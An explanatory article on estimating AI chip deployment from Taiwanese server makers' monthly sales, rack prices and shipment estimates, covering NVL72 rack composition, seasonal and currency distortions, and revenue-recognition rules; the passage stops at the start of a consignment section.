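# Server makers' sales and rack shipments as indicators of AI chip deployment

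## From chip to server rack: the stages and the companies

An AI accelerator is a chip that trains or runs AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Before an accelerator can be used, a manufacturer has to attach it to a circuit board, build the board into a server, and usually fit the server into a rack with its power supply, cooling and network cables. A handful of companies, most of them Taiwanese, do this work for much of the world's supply. They publish sales figures sooner or more often than Nvidia or the cloud companies that run the finished machines. Investors and researchers use those figures, along with analysts' estimates of rack shipments, as early evidence of how many AI chips are going into service.

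Server makers' figures are indirect evidence of deployment. Chips are deployed when they are installed in a data centre, powered and usable, and factory figures all describe earlier stages. Server makers also report revenue but seldom chip counts. The stages are easy to confuse because the same GPU passes through several companies and appears in the accounts of more than one.

Those companies fall into two groups. Original design manufacturers (ODMs) design and build servers for others to use or sell. The most important ODMs for AI are Foxconn (Hon Hai), Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn, all Taiwanese. In the server trade, original equipment manufacturers (OEMs) are brands such as Dell, Supermicro, HPE and Lenovo, which sell servers under their own names even if another company assembled them. The largest cloud companies often buy directly from ODMs instead. According to Morgan Stanley's *Analysis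 of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (2026), the same rack costs more from an OEM because the OEM adds its own profit and other charges.

### From package to data centre

Most of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs go into one product, the NVL72 rack, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Inside the rack, a dedicated network called NVLink connects 72 GPUs so that they work as one machine. GB200 and GB300 are the Blackwell versions of the rack. Their successor, VR200, pairs Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU with a processor named Vera.

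A GPU for such a rack starts as a package, the finished component that can be mounted on a circuit board. A Rubin package holds eight stacks of memory and two large pieces of silicon that do the computing, under a metal lid that spreads the heat.

From there on, the trade describes progress by assembly levels numbered 1 to 12. The scope of each level varies with the manufacturer, the product and the project, according to *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a glossary page from the Taiwanese server maker GIGABYTE. The levels to know for AI servers are 6, 10, 11 and 12.

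Level 6 (L6) covers boards and partly built servers. GIGABYTE's L6 product is a "barebones" machine, which has a motherboard, chassis, power supply and cooling but may still lack its processors. In Nvidia's racks, the L6 product is a computing board with the GPUs already on it, and this difference matters when counting chips. According to *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024), the GB200 board carries two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace CPU, Nvidia's own general-purpose processor, which runs the rest of the machine. Nvidia calls such a board a "superchip".

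Wistron opened a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, in July 2026 to make the GB300 board. Nvidia's *Built in Fort Worth* gives its planned output as tens of thousands of boards a month. Every 10,000 boards carry 20,000 GPUs, enough to fill about 278 racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the plant at only about 5% of the company's total output, according to TrendForce's *Wistron Produces First U.S.-Made GB300 Baseboard*.

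The board maker sends a tested board to the next factory, which builds it into a tray. The company that sells the board may not be the one that made it. In the Blackwell generation, many companies made trays, and Chu and colleagues explain that these companies bought their boards from Nvidia, whichever factory had produced them.

Level 10 (L10) is a complete server. Workers install any missing parts, such as memory, storage and network cards, then load the firmware and run boot checks and stress tests. In an NVL72 rack, the L10 product is the compute tray, a flat unit that slides into the rack and holds two boards, with four GPUs and two CPUs in total. An ordinary server is ready for a customer to use at this point, but a compute tray still has to be connected to the other trays through switch chips elsewhere in the rack.

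At level 11 (L11), the integrator assembles the trays into a rack. It slides them into the frame with the network switches, connects power, data cables and coolant pipes, and brings the firmware on every device to a matching version. It then tests the whole rack for power, temperature, coolant flow and leaks, which can take some time, before the rack leaves the factory as a single unit.

At Level 12 (L12), the integrator joins several racks into a cluster, checks the network between them, installs common software and may run the customer's own workloads. Clusters have no standard size. GIGABYTE's product goes up to 256 GPUs in eight racks, while other clusters hold thousands. After L12 work in a factory, people at the data centre still have to connect the racks to power, cooling and the site's network.

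One ODM can handle a GPU server at several of these levels and in more than one country. Wiwynn, for example, makes boards and chassis in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, according to its *AI Infrastructure*. It then ships them by air or sea to plants closer to customers, in Mexico, Czechia or Johor Bahru itself, where it assembles the servers, tests the racks and sends them out for delivery.

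Morgan Stanley estimated that ODMs add about $108,000 of value to one GB300 rack, or 2.7% of its price. That includes about $12,000 for assembling and testing the compute boards, $29,000 for the compute trays and $22,000 for the rack itself, with the rest coming from switch trays, cooling parts and other items. Nearly all of the remaining price is the cost of parts, above all the GPUs. For VR200 the estimate rises to about $150,000, partly because the new design has extra modules to assemble, but the rack's price rises faster.

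### The eight-GPU server and the NVL72 rack

Nvidia still sells its older product form, the eight-GPU server, or HGX. The GPU modules share a baseboard with the switch chips that connect them. In the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell, two x86 processors (the kind in most ordinary servers) ran the rest of the machine. The Rubin version is the HGX Rubin NVL8. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes it as a product for x86 servers, and Nvidia now offers Vera CPUs as an alternative.

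An HGX server is complete at L10, and the buyer decides how many to put in a rack. GIGABYTE's 256-GPU cluster has four to a rack, which makes 32 GPUs. A "rack" of such servers is therefore a different quantity from an NVL72 rack, whose contents Nvidia fixes:

- 18 compute trays × 2 boards × 2 GPU packages = 72 GPU packages
- 18 compute trays × 2 boards × 1 CPU = 36 CPUs
- 9 switch trays, with two switch chips each in GB200 and four each in VR200

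Patel and colleagues count 5,184 copper cables between the GPUs and the switches in the GB200 rack. The rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA lists the same totals for the newest version on its Vera Rubin product page.

Two variants of GB200 make it harder to estimate GPU numbers from rack or board counts. A full NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, compared with at most 12 for a rack of general-purpose servers, and few data centres could supply and cool that in 2024. Nvidia therefore also offered the NVL36x2, which consists of two neighbouring racks of 36 GPUs each, connected by cables. A 72-GPU system can thus be counted as one rack or two. Patel and colleagues also described a custom board, mainly for Meta, with one GPU per CPU instead of two, so the number of GPUs per GB200 board varies. The current generation, VR200, comes only as a single 72-GPU rack, which avoids the ambiguity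 in rack counts.

### Packages and dies

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Hopper GPUs have one compute die each. Blackwell and Rubin packages have two, joined by a fast connection. Nvidia has twice changed whether it calls such a package one GPU or two.

Nvidia at first counted each package as one GPU, hence the 72 in NVL72. In March 2025 Huang told the company's GTC conference that this had been a mistake. "Blackwell is really two GPUs in one Blackwell chip," he said, and from Rubin onwards each die would count as a GPU (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025). The coming Rubin rack would therefore be called NVL144, though it would hold the same 72 packages (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, 2025). Eight-module servers of the GB300's generation likewise became "NVL16". In January 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages and to the name NVL72.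 Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, told reporters that the company was "just being consistent" with its practice for Blackwell (CRN Asia).

| Unit | GPU packages | GPU dies | CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard computing board (GB200, GB300, VR200) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Compute tray | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 144 | 36 |
| Eight-GPU server (Blackwell or Rubin) | 8 | 16 | usually 2 |

Counting dies instead of packages can greatly change a growth rate. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports Huang's comparison, at the same conference, of purchases by four large cloud companies. They had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and, less than three months into 2025, 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies. The increase is 38% in packages or 177% in dies, and both figures are correct. Because a rack holds 72 packages, dividing 3.6 million by 72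 gives twice the true number of racks. Halving the die count to get packages won't always work for later products, since Huang also announced a successor, Rubin Ultra, with four dies per package.

### Which company works at which stage

According to Chu and colleagues, Wistron and Foxconn make most of the computing boards for both Blackwell and Rubin. Tray assembly has become more concentrated. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated lines for Rubin trays, and smaller manufacturers either order trays from those three or assemble them without automation.

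Nvidia may take over more of this step. TrendForce relayed reports that Nvidia plans to supply its partners with finished VR200 trays, which likely make up around 90% of a server's cost. The partners would still build the outer chassis, fit power supplies, and assemble and test the rack, but would have little left to design. ODMs would also buy trays from Nvidia instead of boards.

A dollar of Nvidia's revenue can correspond to hardware at quite different stages of completion. *Business*, the opening part of the company's annual report for fiscal 2026, describes deliveries as rack-scale systems, subsystems or modules. *Segment Information*, a note to the same year's accounts, lists ODMs, OEMs, cloud companies and system integrators among Nvidia's direct customers.

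Foxconn and Quanta play their largest role in rack assembly. *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical spec upgrades* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broker KGI, attributes 80–90% of demand for Nvidia's racks to Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron combined. Foxconn and Quanta also build servers around Google's custom accelerators, so growth in their sales may not come from Nvidia products.

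Wiwynn depends even more on chips from companies other than Nvidia. It works for the largest cloud companies, and KGI names it as a beneficiary of Amazon's custom accelerators and as the main assembler of racks with AMD chips, chiefly for Meta. Its sales are useful evidence about accelerators that don't appear in Nvidia's accounts, but they are a poor indicator of how many Nvidia chips are being deployed.

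Dell and Supermicro sell servers to companies that don't buy directly from an ODM. KGI lists Dell, along with Oracle and Microsoft, among the major customers for Nvidia's racks, so the same rack can appear first in an ODM's sales and then in Dell's.

### The public figures at each stage

The ODMs' figures come out soonest, because Taiwanese rules require listed companies to publish each month's sales by the tenth of the next month. Foxconn released its sales for the third quarter of 2025 on 5 October, five days after the quarter closed, according to a news item carried alongside I-Connect007's *Wistron Brings NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPUs*. Nvidia takes about a month. On 26 August it reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July (NVIDIA, 2026). Regular rack counts come from brokers, who estimate them partly by asking suppliers and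 customers. Cloud companies publish their capital spending, but that covers buildings and much else besides chips.

| Stage | Who publishes | How often | How soon | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, boards and systems that Nvidia sells | Nvidia | Quarterly | About a month after the quarter | US dollars |
| The same | Nvidia executives, in speeches | Irregularly | No schedule | GPU packages or dies |
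| Boards, trays and racks (L6 to L11) | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn | Monthly | By the tenth of the next month | New Taiwan dollars, all products together |
| Racks from each ODM | Morgan Stanley | Monthly series, in research notes | No fixed date | Racks (estimates) |
| Racks from all ODMs | KGI | Yearly totals, in research notes | No fixed date; includes forecasts | Racks (estimates) |
| Servers and racks under a brand name | Dell, Supermicro | Quarterly | About four to six weeks after the quarter | US dollars of revenue; at Dell also AI server orders and backlog (orders not yet delivered) |
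| Customer sites | Cloud companies | Quarterly | About a month after the quarter | US dollars of capital spending, including buildings |

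## Monthly sales reports of Taiwanese server makers

### The reporting rule

Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act requires companies with publicly issued securities to announce and file the previous month's "operating status" by the 10th of each month. This wording comes from *證券交易法增訂第五章之一章名、第一百六十五條之一至第一百六十五條之三條文* (2012), the official text of an amendment, issued by Taiwan's presidential office (總統府). Companies must file their full accounts within 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters and within three months of the end of the year.

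Electronics manufacturers report their operating status as revenue. According to an official checklist of disclosure duties, *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013), companies outside the financial sector must enter their consolidated operating revenue in the Market Observation Post System, a public online database. The government also offers the figures as a free dataset, *Monthly Summary of Operating Income of Listed Companies* (2015).

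Consolidated revenue includes subsidiaries' sales but excludes sales between companies in the group. Before 2013, the reporting rule covered only the parent company's own sales, according to *上市(櫃)月營收盈餘* (2020), a guide from TEJ, a Taiwanese provider of financial data. A chart that spans January 2013 therefore combines parent-only revenue with consolidated revenue.

The monthly figure is also unaudited. Article 36 requires accountants to review the quarterly reports and audit the annual one, but it doesn't require either for monthly sales. Foxconn labels its sales as unaudited in the title of its filing, Hon Hai's *Un-Audited Monthly Sales Ended October 31, 2026* (2026). The numbers change little after they are first reported. Foxconn first reported October sales of NT$1,305.32 billion (NT$ is the Taiwan dollar), and a month later revised them to NT$1,305.17 billion, a change of about 0.01%.

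In a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, *Impact of Monthly Revenue Announcement to Investment Strategy*, Shen (2015) calls the monthly reporting system unique to Taiwan. Shen examined 18,782 announcements from 2013 and 2014 and found that share prices tended to move with the news, more sharply when it was bad. Investors evidently learn something new about a company from these reports, but the required figure is a single total for all its products. It doesn't separate AI servers from notebook computers or phones, and it doesn't include unit counts.

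### The latest figures

Foxconn published its November sales on 5 December 2026. They were NT$1,260.8 billion, 49.3% more than a year earlier and 3.4% less than in October, according to *雲端引擎停不下！鴻海11月營收1兆2,608億 AI拉貨增49%* from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網. Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn have until 10 December to report their November sales, so the table compares October sales. The figures for Quanta and Wistron come from 黃 (2026), *廣達10月營收年增翻倍！前10月突破3.3兆元 緯創緊追在後*, published by Newtalk.

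| Company | Revenue in October 2026 (NT$ billion) | Change on October 2025 | Change, January–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | 1,305.3 | +45.7% | +40.4% |
| Wistron | 402.6 | +117.6% | +99.5% |
| Quanta | 353.3 | +104% | +99.9% |

Wiwynn's sales for January to October were 54% higher than in the same months of 2025. Wistron's total includes the sales of Wiwynn, its subsidiary, so adding the two companies' totals would count Wiwynn's sales twice.

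黃 also lists Compal, a contract manufacturer better known for notebooks, whose sales grew 22% over the same ten months. Compal reports in the same currency and buys many of the same components, so the much faster growth at Quanta and Wistron is probably due in large part to AI servers. That doesn't mean they shipped twice as many, because server prices have changed and accounting methods can change too. 三立新聞網's *明年迎Vera Rubin放量潮！「這檔老AI」目標價卻遭調降 法人揭致命關鍵* reports that a local investment adviser is watching for Quanta to move to consignment, in which customers supply the chips and Quanta's revenue no longer includes the cost of those chips.

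### Separating AI servers from everything else

Analysts begin with what the company discloses about its products. Foxconn sorts its sales into four categories: cloud and networking, consumer products (largely phones), computers, and components. Each month it describes how each category did in words rather than numbers.

In November, Foxconn's cloud and networking sales grew significantly from October because of AI orders. Component sales were about flat, and sales of consumer products and computers fell slightly. Its total sales fell by 3.4%, even though its AI business was probably growing.

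Foxconn's total revenue rose 12.7% in October from September, which Tu (2026), in *Foxconn October revenue tops NT$1.3T on consumer and AI demand*, attributes to strong growth in consumer products, computers and components. Someone who used total revenue to measure AI server sales would have inferred a jump in October and a decline in November, and would probably have been wrong about November at least.

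The quarterly results include figures for each category. Cloud and networking made up 54% of Foxconn's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead* (2026). Dow Jones' *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026) puts total revenue for the quarter at NT$3.016 trillion, so the category brought in about NT$1.63 trillion. This overstates AI server revenue because the category also includes ordinary servers and network equipment.

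The next step is to estimate the share of revenue that comes from AI servers alone. Morgan Stanley has published such estimates for 2026. Multiplying each one by October's revenue gives a rough figure for the month:

| Company | AI servers as share of 2026 revenue (Morgan Stanley) | Implied AI server revenue, October 2026 (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta | 68% | 240 |
| Wistron | 35% | 141 |
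| Foxconn | 32% | 418 |

Foxconn has by far the largest AI server business, but AI servers make up a smaller share of its revenue than of the other companies' revenue. Its total revenue is therefore a poor guide to its AI server sales from one month to the next. If AI server revenue rises 10% and everything else stays the same, Quanta's total revenue rises 6.8%. Foxconn's rises only 3.2%, an increase that an ordinary swing in phone orders can easily hide.

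Quanta's own disclosures are roughly consistent with Morgan Stanley's estimate of 68%. AI servers bring in about 75–80% of Quanta's server revenue, according to *筆電越賣越少，營收卻衝破4,200億？* (2026) in the Taiwanese investment weekly 理財周刊. Quanta expects servers of all kinds to reach 85–90% of its total revenue in 2027, according to *#緯創 新聞*, a page of items on Taiwanese manufacturers on the news site 鉅亨網. Multiplying the two ranges gives an AI share of 64–72% of total revenue. This is only a rough check because the first range describes 2026 and the second is a forecast for 2027.

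Wistron's AI server revenue is harder to estimate. Servers of all kinds made up 83% of its revenue in the third quarter and notebooks 12%, but 鉅亨網's headline describes the 83% as "AI servers". Wistron's revenue for the quarter was NT$1,149 billion, so 83% gives NT$954 billion of AI servers, while Morgan Stanley's 35% gives NT$402 billion. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap. Definitions may account for some of it too, because Wistron's total includes Wiwynn's servers with custom accelerators, which an analyst may or may not count as AI servers. An AI share is therefore of little use unless it is clear which servers it covers.

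A yearly share also can't show which business changed between two months. Applying 68% to Quanta's September and October revenue gives AI revenue of NT$221 billion and NT$240 billion, but that 8.6% rise is just the growth in total revenue. To find out which business changed, analysts need monthly information about at least one of Quanta's other products, and they have it for notebooks.

### Quanta in April and October 2026

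News reports on Quanta's monthly sales usually give the number of notebooks it shipped. Notebooks are Quanta's other well-known product, and their shipments vary widely, so notebook sales are the obvious thing to subtract from total sales when estimating server sales.

In April 2026 Quanta's revenue fell 6%, from about NT$362 billion to NT$340 billion, most likely because it shipped fewer notebooks. Notebook shipments fell 34%, from about 5.3 million to 3.5 million, while estimates of Quanta's rack shipments barely changed. Someone who saw only the revenue figure might conclude that AI server sales had weakened.

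The size of the drop is consistent with a fall in notebook sales. If notebooks account for all of it, selling 1.8 million fewer reduced Quanta's revenue by NT$22 billion, or about NT$12,000 (roughly US$370) each. The third quarter gives an independent range for the price. If servers made up 85–90% of that quarter's revenue of NT$1,116 billion, the remaining 10–15%, spread over 9.6 million notebooks, comes to between NT$12,000 and NT$17,000 each. The true average is probably somewhat lower, since the remainder also includes Quanta's other products.

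In October, by contrast, Quanta's revenue rose 8.6%, or NT$28 billion, although its notebook shipments fell from 4.2 million in September to 2.7 million. If notebooks sold for NT$12,000 each, notebook revenue fell by NT$18 billion, so revenue from the rest of the business must have risen by NT$46 billion. That is a 17% increase, about twice the growth rate of total revenue. At NT$17,000 a notebook, the increase would be 21%.

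The table repeats the subtraction for each month from March to October, at NT$12,000 per notebook. The figures for March to May are approximate because they come from quarterly totals and monthly percentage changes.

| Month, 2026 | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change on month | Notebooks (millions) | Revenue without notebooks (NT$ billion, estimate) | Change on month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 362 | | 5.3 | 298 | |
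| April | 340 | −6% | 3.5 | 298 | 0% |
| May | 311 | −8% | 3.5 | 269 | −10% |
| June | 385 | +24% | 4.5 | 331 | +23% |
| July | 366 | −5% | 2.8 | 333 | 0% |
| August | 424 | +16% | 2.6 | 393 | +18% |
| September | 325 | −23% | 4.2 | 275 | −30% |
| October | 353 | +9% | 2.7 | 321 | +17% |

April's figure is zero by construction because the notebook price came from that month, so July is a fairer test. DIGITIMES's *廣達7月營收創單月次高 NB出貨月減38%* (2026) reports a 4.9% fall in revenue and a 38% fall in notebook shipments. At the same notebook price, revenue from the rest of the business would be almost unchanged.

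The error is reversed in September, when a jump of 1.6 million in notebook shipments cushioned a fall of about 30% in other revenue. 三立新聞網's *9月營收月減23% 法人卻喊「這大廠」目標價400元！關鍵原因曝光* attributes the weak month to slower orders from cloud customers and the timing of projects. October's 17% rise was only a partial recovery, leaving revenue without notebooks 18% lower than in August.

Swings this large are a reason not to rely on a single month. A three-month average is steadier, and if each period contains one quarter-end month, the notebook cycle affects both periods similarly. Revenue excluding notebooks averaged about NT$311 billion from May to July and NT$330 billion from August to October, a rise of 6%.

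The last two columns still don't measure AI servers alone, because they include ordinary servers and Quanta's other products. They also rise when the price per server rises, even if Quanta sells no more servers. An unusually expensive mix of notebooks in a given month would distort them too.

### Quarter-ends, phone seasons and the Lunar New Year

Some of the movement in monthly sales comes from the quarterly cycle in notebook shipments. Quanta's notebook shipments peaked in March, June and September, then dropped by a third or more the following month. Their 28.6% rise in June helped bring revenue to a then-record high, though servers contributed more, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器與NB出貨同步升溫 廣達6月營收創新高* (2026). Quanta's totals for April, July and October therefore tend to make its server business look weaker than it is. Servers had no such regular pattern in these months, as revenue excluding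 notebooks rose strongly in June and fell steeply in September.

Foxconn's largest seasonal effect comes from phones, above all Apple's iPhone, whose new models usually come out in September. Foxconn's total sales rose 26% from August to September 2026 and another 13% in October. IT之家's *鸿海精密 11 月销售额达 1.26 万亿新台币创新高，同比增长 49%* (2026) reports that the company's outlook for the fourth quarter mentions both growth in AI and the traditional peak season for consumer electronics. Morgan Stanley's 32% AI share is an estimate for the whole year, so it is probably too high for a month with many new phones, and the NT$418 billion calculated from it for October is probably too high as well.

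Comparing a month's sales with the same month a year earlier removes most of this seasonal effect, because the phone season affects both months, but it doesn't remove the effect of price changes. Foxconn said that higher shipment prices, as well as stronger orders, lifted its sales of consumer products and computers in November, so part of the 49% growth came from higher prices for phones and computers.

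Year-on-year comparisons of monthly sales are unreliable around the Lunar New Year, when many factories in Taiwan and China close or run with fewer workers, because the holiday moves between January and February. It fell on 29 January in 2025 and on 17 February in 2026, so January 2026 had more working days than January 2025, and February 2026 had fewer than February 2025. This makes growth look too high in January 2026 and too low in February. Comparing combined sales for the two months with the same period a year earlier avoids this problem.

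Foxconn's sales in February 2026 were NT$595.8 billion, 36% below its monthly average for January to November. February sales are reduced by the Lunar New Year holiday, the shorter month and the end of the phone season, so a drop of this size is weak evidence that AI orders fell.

### Exchange rates

The reports are in Taiwan dollars, while Nvidia and the American cloud companies report in US dollars. When the Taiwan dollar weakens, a server sold at the same US dollar price brings in more Taiwan dollars, so revenue grows without any increase in shipments.

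This currency effect was large in late 2026. Foxconn's November sales rose 49.3% on the year in Taiwan dollars but about 41.9% in US dollars, according to 三立新聞網. The difference implies that the Taiwan dollar had fallen about 5% against the US dollar. The same shift would reduce Quanta's 104% growth in October to about 94% in US dollars. Even the month-on-month change differs, with a fall of 3.4% in Taiwan dollars becoming one of 5.2% in US dollars.

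The currency can matter less over longer periods. From January to November, Foxconn's sales grew 41.4% in Taiwan dollars and 38.9% in US dollars. An analyst comparing an ODM's sales with Nvidia's should convert each month's sales at that month's average exchange rate. Converting a whole year at the latest rate would apply November's weak Taiwan dollar to sales from months when it was stronger.

### Units

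Many of the original reports are in Chinese, which groups large numbers differently from English. The unit 億 is 100 million, so dividing a figure in 億 by ten converts it to billions. For example, Quanta's October revenue appears as 3,532.5 億元, which is NT$353.25 billion. In these reports, 兆 is a trillion, or 10,000 億.

Forgetting this step makes a figure ten times too large. The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES appears to have published such a figure for Wiwynn's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Wistron's accounts include Wiwynn, so a revenue figure for Wiwynn above Wistron's NT$1,149 billion for the quarter is almost certainly wrong.

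Foxconn files its monthly sales in thousands of Taiwan dollars, but an automatic summary on the financial website Investegate left out the word "thousands". It gave October's sales as NT$1,305,319,612, or about US$40 million, when they were about US$40 billion.

IT之家, a Chinese technology site, made a different mistake when it converted Foxconn's November sales into yuan. It dropped the 兆 and converted only the remaining 2,608 億, which gave 52.8 billion yuan. The correct figure at the same exchange rate is about 255 billion. The article converted the previous year's sales correctly, to 170.8 billion yuan, so sales fell by 69% according to its yuan figures, although the same paragraph reports a rise of 49%.

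## Converting revenue into racks and chips

Taking phones, notebooks and ordinary servers out of an ODM's sales leaves an estimate of its AI server revenue. Analysts turn that revenue into chips by dividing it by the price of a rack and multiplying by the number of chips in each rack:

> chips = company revenue × AI server share × share from the rack type in question ÷ price per rack × chips per rack

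Both shares are fractions of revenue, not of units. The rack type has to be a single product, such as the GB300 NVL72, because prices differ widely between products.

### A worked example: Quanta's third quarter

Quanta's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was NT$1,115.5 billion, according to 黃. That is about US$33.9 billion at NT$32.9 to the dollar, the rate Lee (2026) used in early November in *Wiwynn posts record 3Q26 revenue and profit, boosts US, Malaysia investment*.

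| Input | Where it comes from | Quanta, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Published accounts | US$33.9 billion |
| AI server share | Company remarks, brokers' estimates | 68% |
| Share from GB300 racks | Analyst's assumption | 80% |
| Price per rack | Brokers' estimates | $3.99 million |
| GPUs per rack | Nvidia's specification | 72 |
| Result | | About 4,600 racks, or 332,000 GPUs |

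The 80% share is illustrative, because Quanta's sales reports don't divide AI revenue between Nvidia racks and servers with custom accelerators. 理財周刊 reported in September that the GB300 had become Quanta's main AI platform, which supports a high share but doesn't establish the exact figure. Some analysts may derive the share from an estimate of rack shipments, in which case the formula returns that estimate and can't be used to check it.

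An AI share that is 10% too high makes the chip count 10% too high, and a rack price that is 10% too high makes it about 9% too low. Several modest errors that push the count in the same direction can double it, even when each input is plausible. With an AI share of 64%, a GB300 share of 60% and a price of $4.4 million per rack, Quanta's quarter comes to about 3,000 racks. With 72%, 90% and $3.6 million, it comes to about 6,100.

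Estimates of growth in chip counts are more reliable than the counts themselves as long as the percentage error in the assumed rack price stays the same. If the assumed price is 10% too low in two successive quarters, both chip counts are 11% too high, but the growth between them is correct. The growth rate is wrong when the real price changes and the analyst keeps using the old one, which is the main danger in late 2026, as ODMs move from the GB300 to the VR200.

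### Rack prices and their parts

ODMs don't publish their rack prices. Morgan Stanley estimated them in May 2026 by adding up the cost of the parts and the ODM's own work, based partly on enquiries among suppliers. It put a GB200 rack at $3.33 million, a GB300 at $3.99 million and a VR200 at $7.80 million. These estimates are for what a cloud company pays an ODM, and a brand such as Dell would charge more.

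| Part | GB300 ($ thousand) | VR200 ($ thousand) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,520 | 3,960 | +57% |
| Memory | 374 | 2,002 | +435% |
| CPUs | 180 | 180 | 0% |
| NVLink switch chips | 65 | 144 | +122% |
| Other networking chips | 261 | 576 | +121% |
| Cooling and power supply | 122 | 148 | +21% |
| Circuit boards, chip substrates and capacitors | 48 | 141 | +196% |
| Other parts | 402 | 623 | +55% |
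| Final rack assembly | 22 | 29 | +29% |
| Total | 3,995 | 7,803 | +95% |

GPUs are still the largest cost, but their share falls from 63% of the GB300's price to 51% of the VR200's. Dividing the GPU cost by the 72 GPUs in each rack shows that Morgan Stanley assumed $35,000 for each Blackwell GPU and $55,000 for each Rubin. These are round estimates, so the rack's total price is also an estimate, even when it is given to many digits. If Rubin GPUs cost $50,000 each, the rack would cost $360,000 less, and a rack count based on the $7.8 million price would be about 5% too low.

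Memory accounts for $1.63 million of the $3.81 million price difference between the two racks, more than the $1.44 million from GPUs. Each VR200 rack contains more memory than a GB300, and memory has become much more expensive since Nvidia launched the GB200. The memory figure presumably excludes the memory stacks inside the GPU packages, whose cost would be part of the GPU price.

Part of the networking increase comes from a VR200 rack having twice as many NVLink switch chips as a GB300 rack, and twice as many ConnectX chips, which link the rack to the wider network.

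Memory prices can also change the price of a rack after its design is fixed. If memory became 50% more expensive and the ODM passed on the full increase, a GB300 rack would cost about 5% more and a VR200 rack about 13% more. An analyst who still divided revenue by the May price would count about 13% too many VR200 racks.

The price also depends on who buys the memory. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million assumes that Nvidia buys the memory modules for the VR200's computing boards and resells them at a 70% gross margin, or more than three times what it paid. If the cloud companies buy these modules directly, the price of the same rack drops to about $6.7 million, so the same revenue represents 16% more racks.

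Equipment outside the rack is another source of error. *Deep Research on AI Server ODMs, Rack-Scale Systems, Liquid Cooling*, a study of the server industry, cites SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs a large cloud company about $3.1 million, or about $3.9 million with storage, external networking and other items. Dividing an ODM's GB200 revenue by $3.9 million therefore gives about 20% too few racks, unless the ODM also sold the additional equipment.

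### How a price rise changes the chip count

At Morgan Stanley's prices, $10 billion of revenue represents:

- about 2,500 GB300 racks, with 180,000 GPUs
- about 1,280 VR200 racks, with 92,000 GPUs

An ODM that switched entirely from one product to the other could therefore report the same revenue while shipping just over half as many GPUs.

During the changeover an ODM sells both products, and analysts need to state whether an equal mix means equal revenue or equal numbers of racks. If each product brings in half of the $10 billion, the ODM has shipped about 1,890 racks with 136,000 GPUs. If each makes up half of the racks, the average price is $5.9 million, and the ODM has shipped about 1,700 racks with 122,000 GPUs. News reports often don't specify whether a product's share is of revenue or of racks.

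Quanta expects to ship slightly fewer high-density AI racks in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, but it expects AI server revenue to rise because the new generation costs more, according to TVBS's *毛利率不如預期！廣達今挫逾3% 法人點2關鍵喊買、降目標價*. A small number of VR200 racks would be enough to cause this. If one rack in ten is a VR200 and the rest are GB300s, the average price rises by 9.5%. Rack shipments could then fall by 5% and revenue would still grow by 4%.

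The gap between growth in rack value and growth in shipments is likely to widen in 2027. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that NVL72 rack shipments will grow by more than 50% that year, while their total value grows by 214% to over $710 billion. If shipments grow by exactly 50%, the average value of a rack would rise by about 109%. An analyst who kept using the 2026 price would conclude that shipments had more than tripled.

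### Buy-and-sell, consignment and agency purchasing

The calculation so far assumes that the ODM buys all the parts and resells them inside the rack, an arrangement known in the trade as buy-and-sell. The ODM's revenue then includes the full cost of the GPUs, although the ODM may earn very little on them.

Under consignment, the customer buys some of the parts and sends them to the ODM. The ODM charges only for its work and the parts it supplied, so its revenue excludes the value of the customer's parts. Agency purchasing has a similar effect, because the ODM orders parts on the customer's behalf but books only a fee, if it charges one.

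Taiwanese companies follow the international accounting standard IFRS 15. Under this standard, a company that controls a good before transferring it to the customer is a "principal" and books the full price as revenue (gross reporting). A company that only arranges for another party to supply the good is an "agent" and books just its fee (net reporting). American rules use almost the same test.

Control isn't always obvious, so the standard gives three indicators that a company is a principal:

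- It is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer ordered.
- It bears the loss if the goods are damaged or left unsold.
- It has some freedom to set the price.

An ODM that buys GPUs from Nvidia, carries the risk of loss and builds them into a rack it has promised to deliver will normally record the whole price as revenue. The accounting is harder to decide if the cloud company has already agreed the GPU price with Nvidia and must take the chips even if it cancels the rack. The ODM then has little control over the price and little risk, so its managers and auditors have to weigh the indicators of whether the ODM controls the GPUs. An invoice in the ODM's name isn't enough to show control, because a company can briefly hold legal title to goods without controlling them.

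Under consignment, the customer supplies the parts. If the customer keeps control of the chips while the ODM works on them, the ODM can't count their value as revenue. Two ODMs can therefore build identical racks for the same cloud company and report very different sales if only one of them works on consignment.

### Revenue per rack when the customer supplies parts

Subtracting the customer's parts from Morgan Stanley's rack prices shows how large the difference can be.

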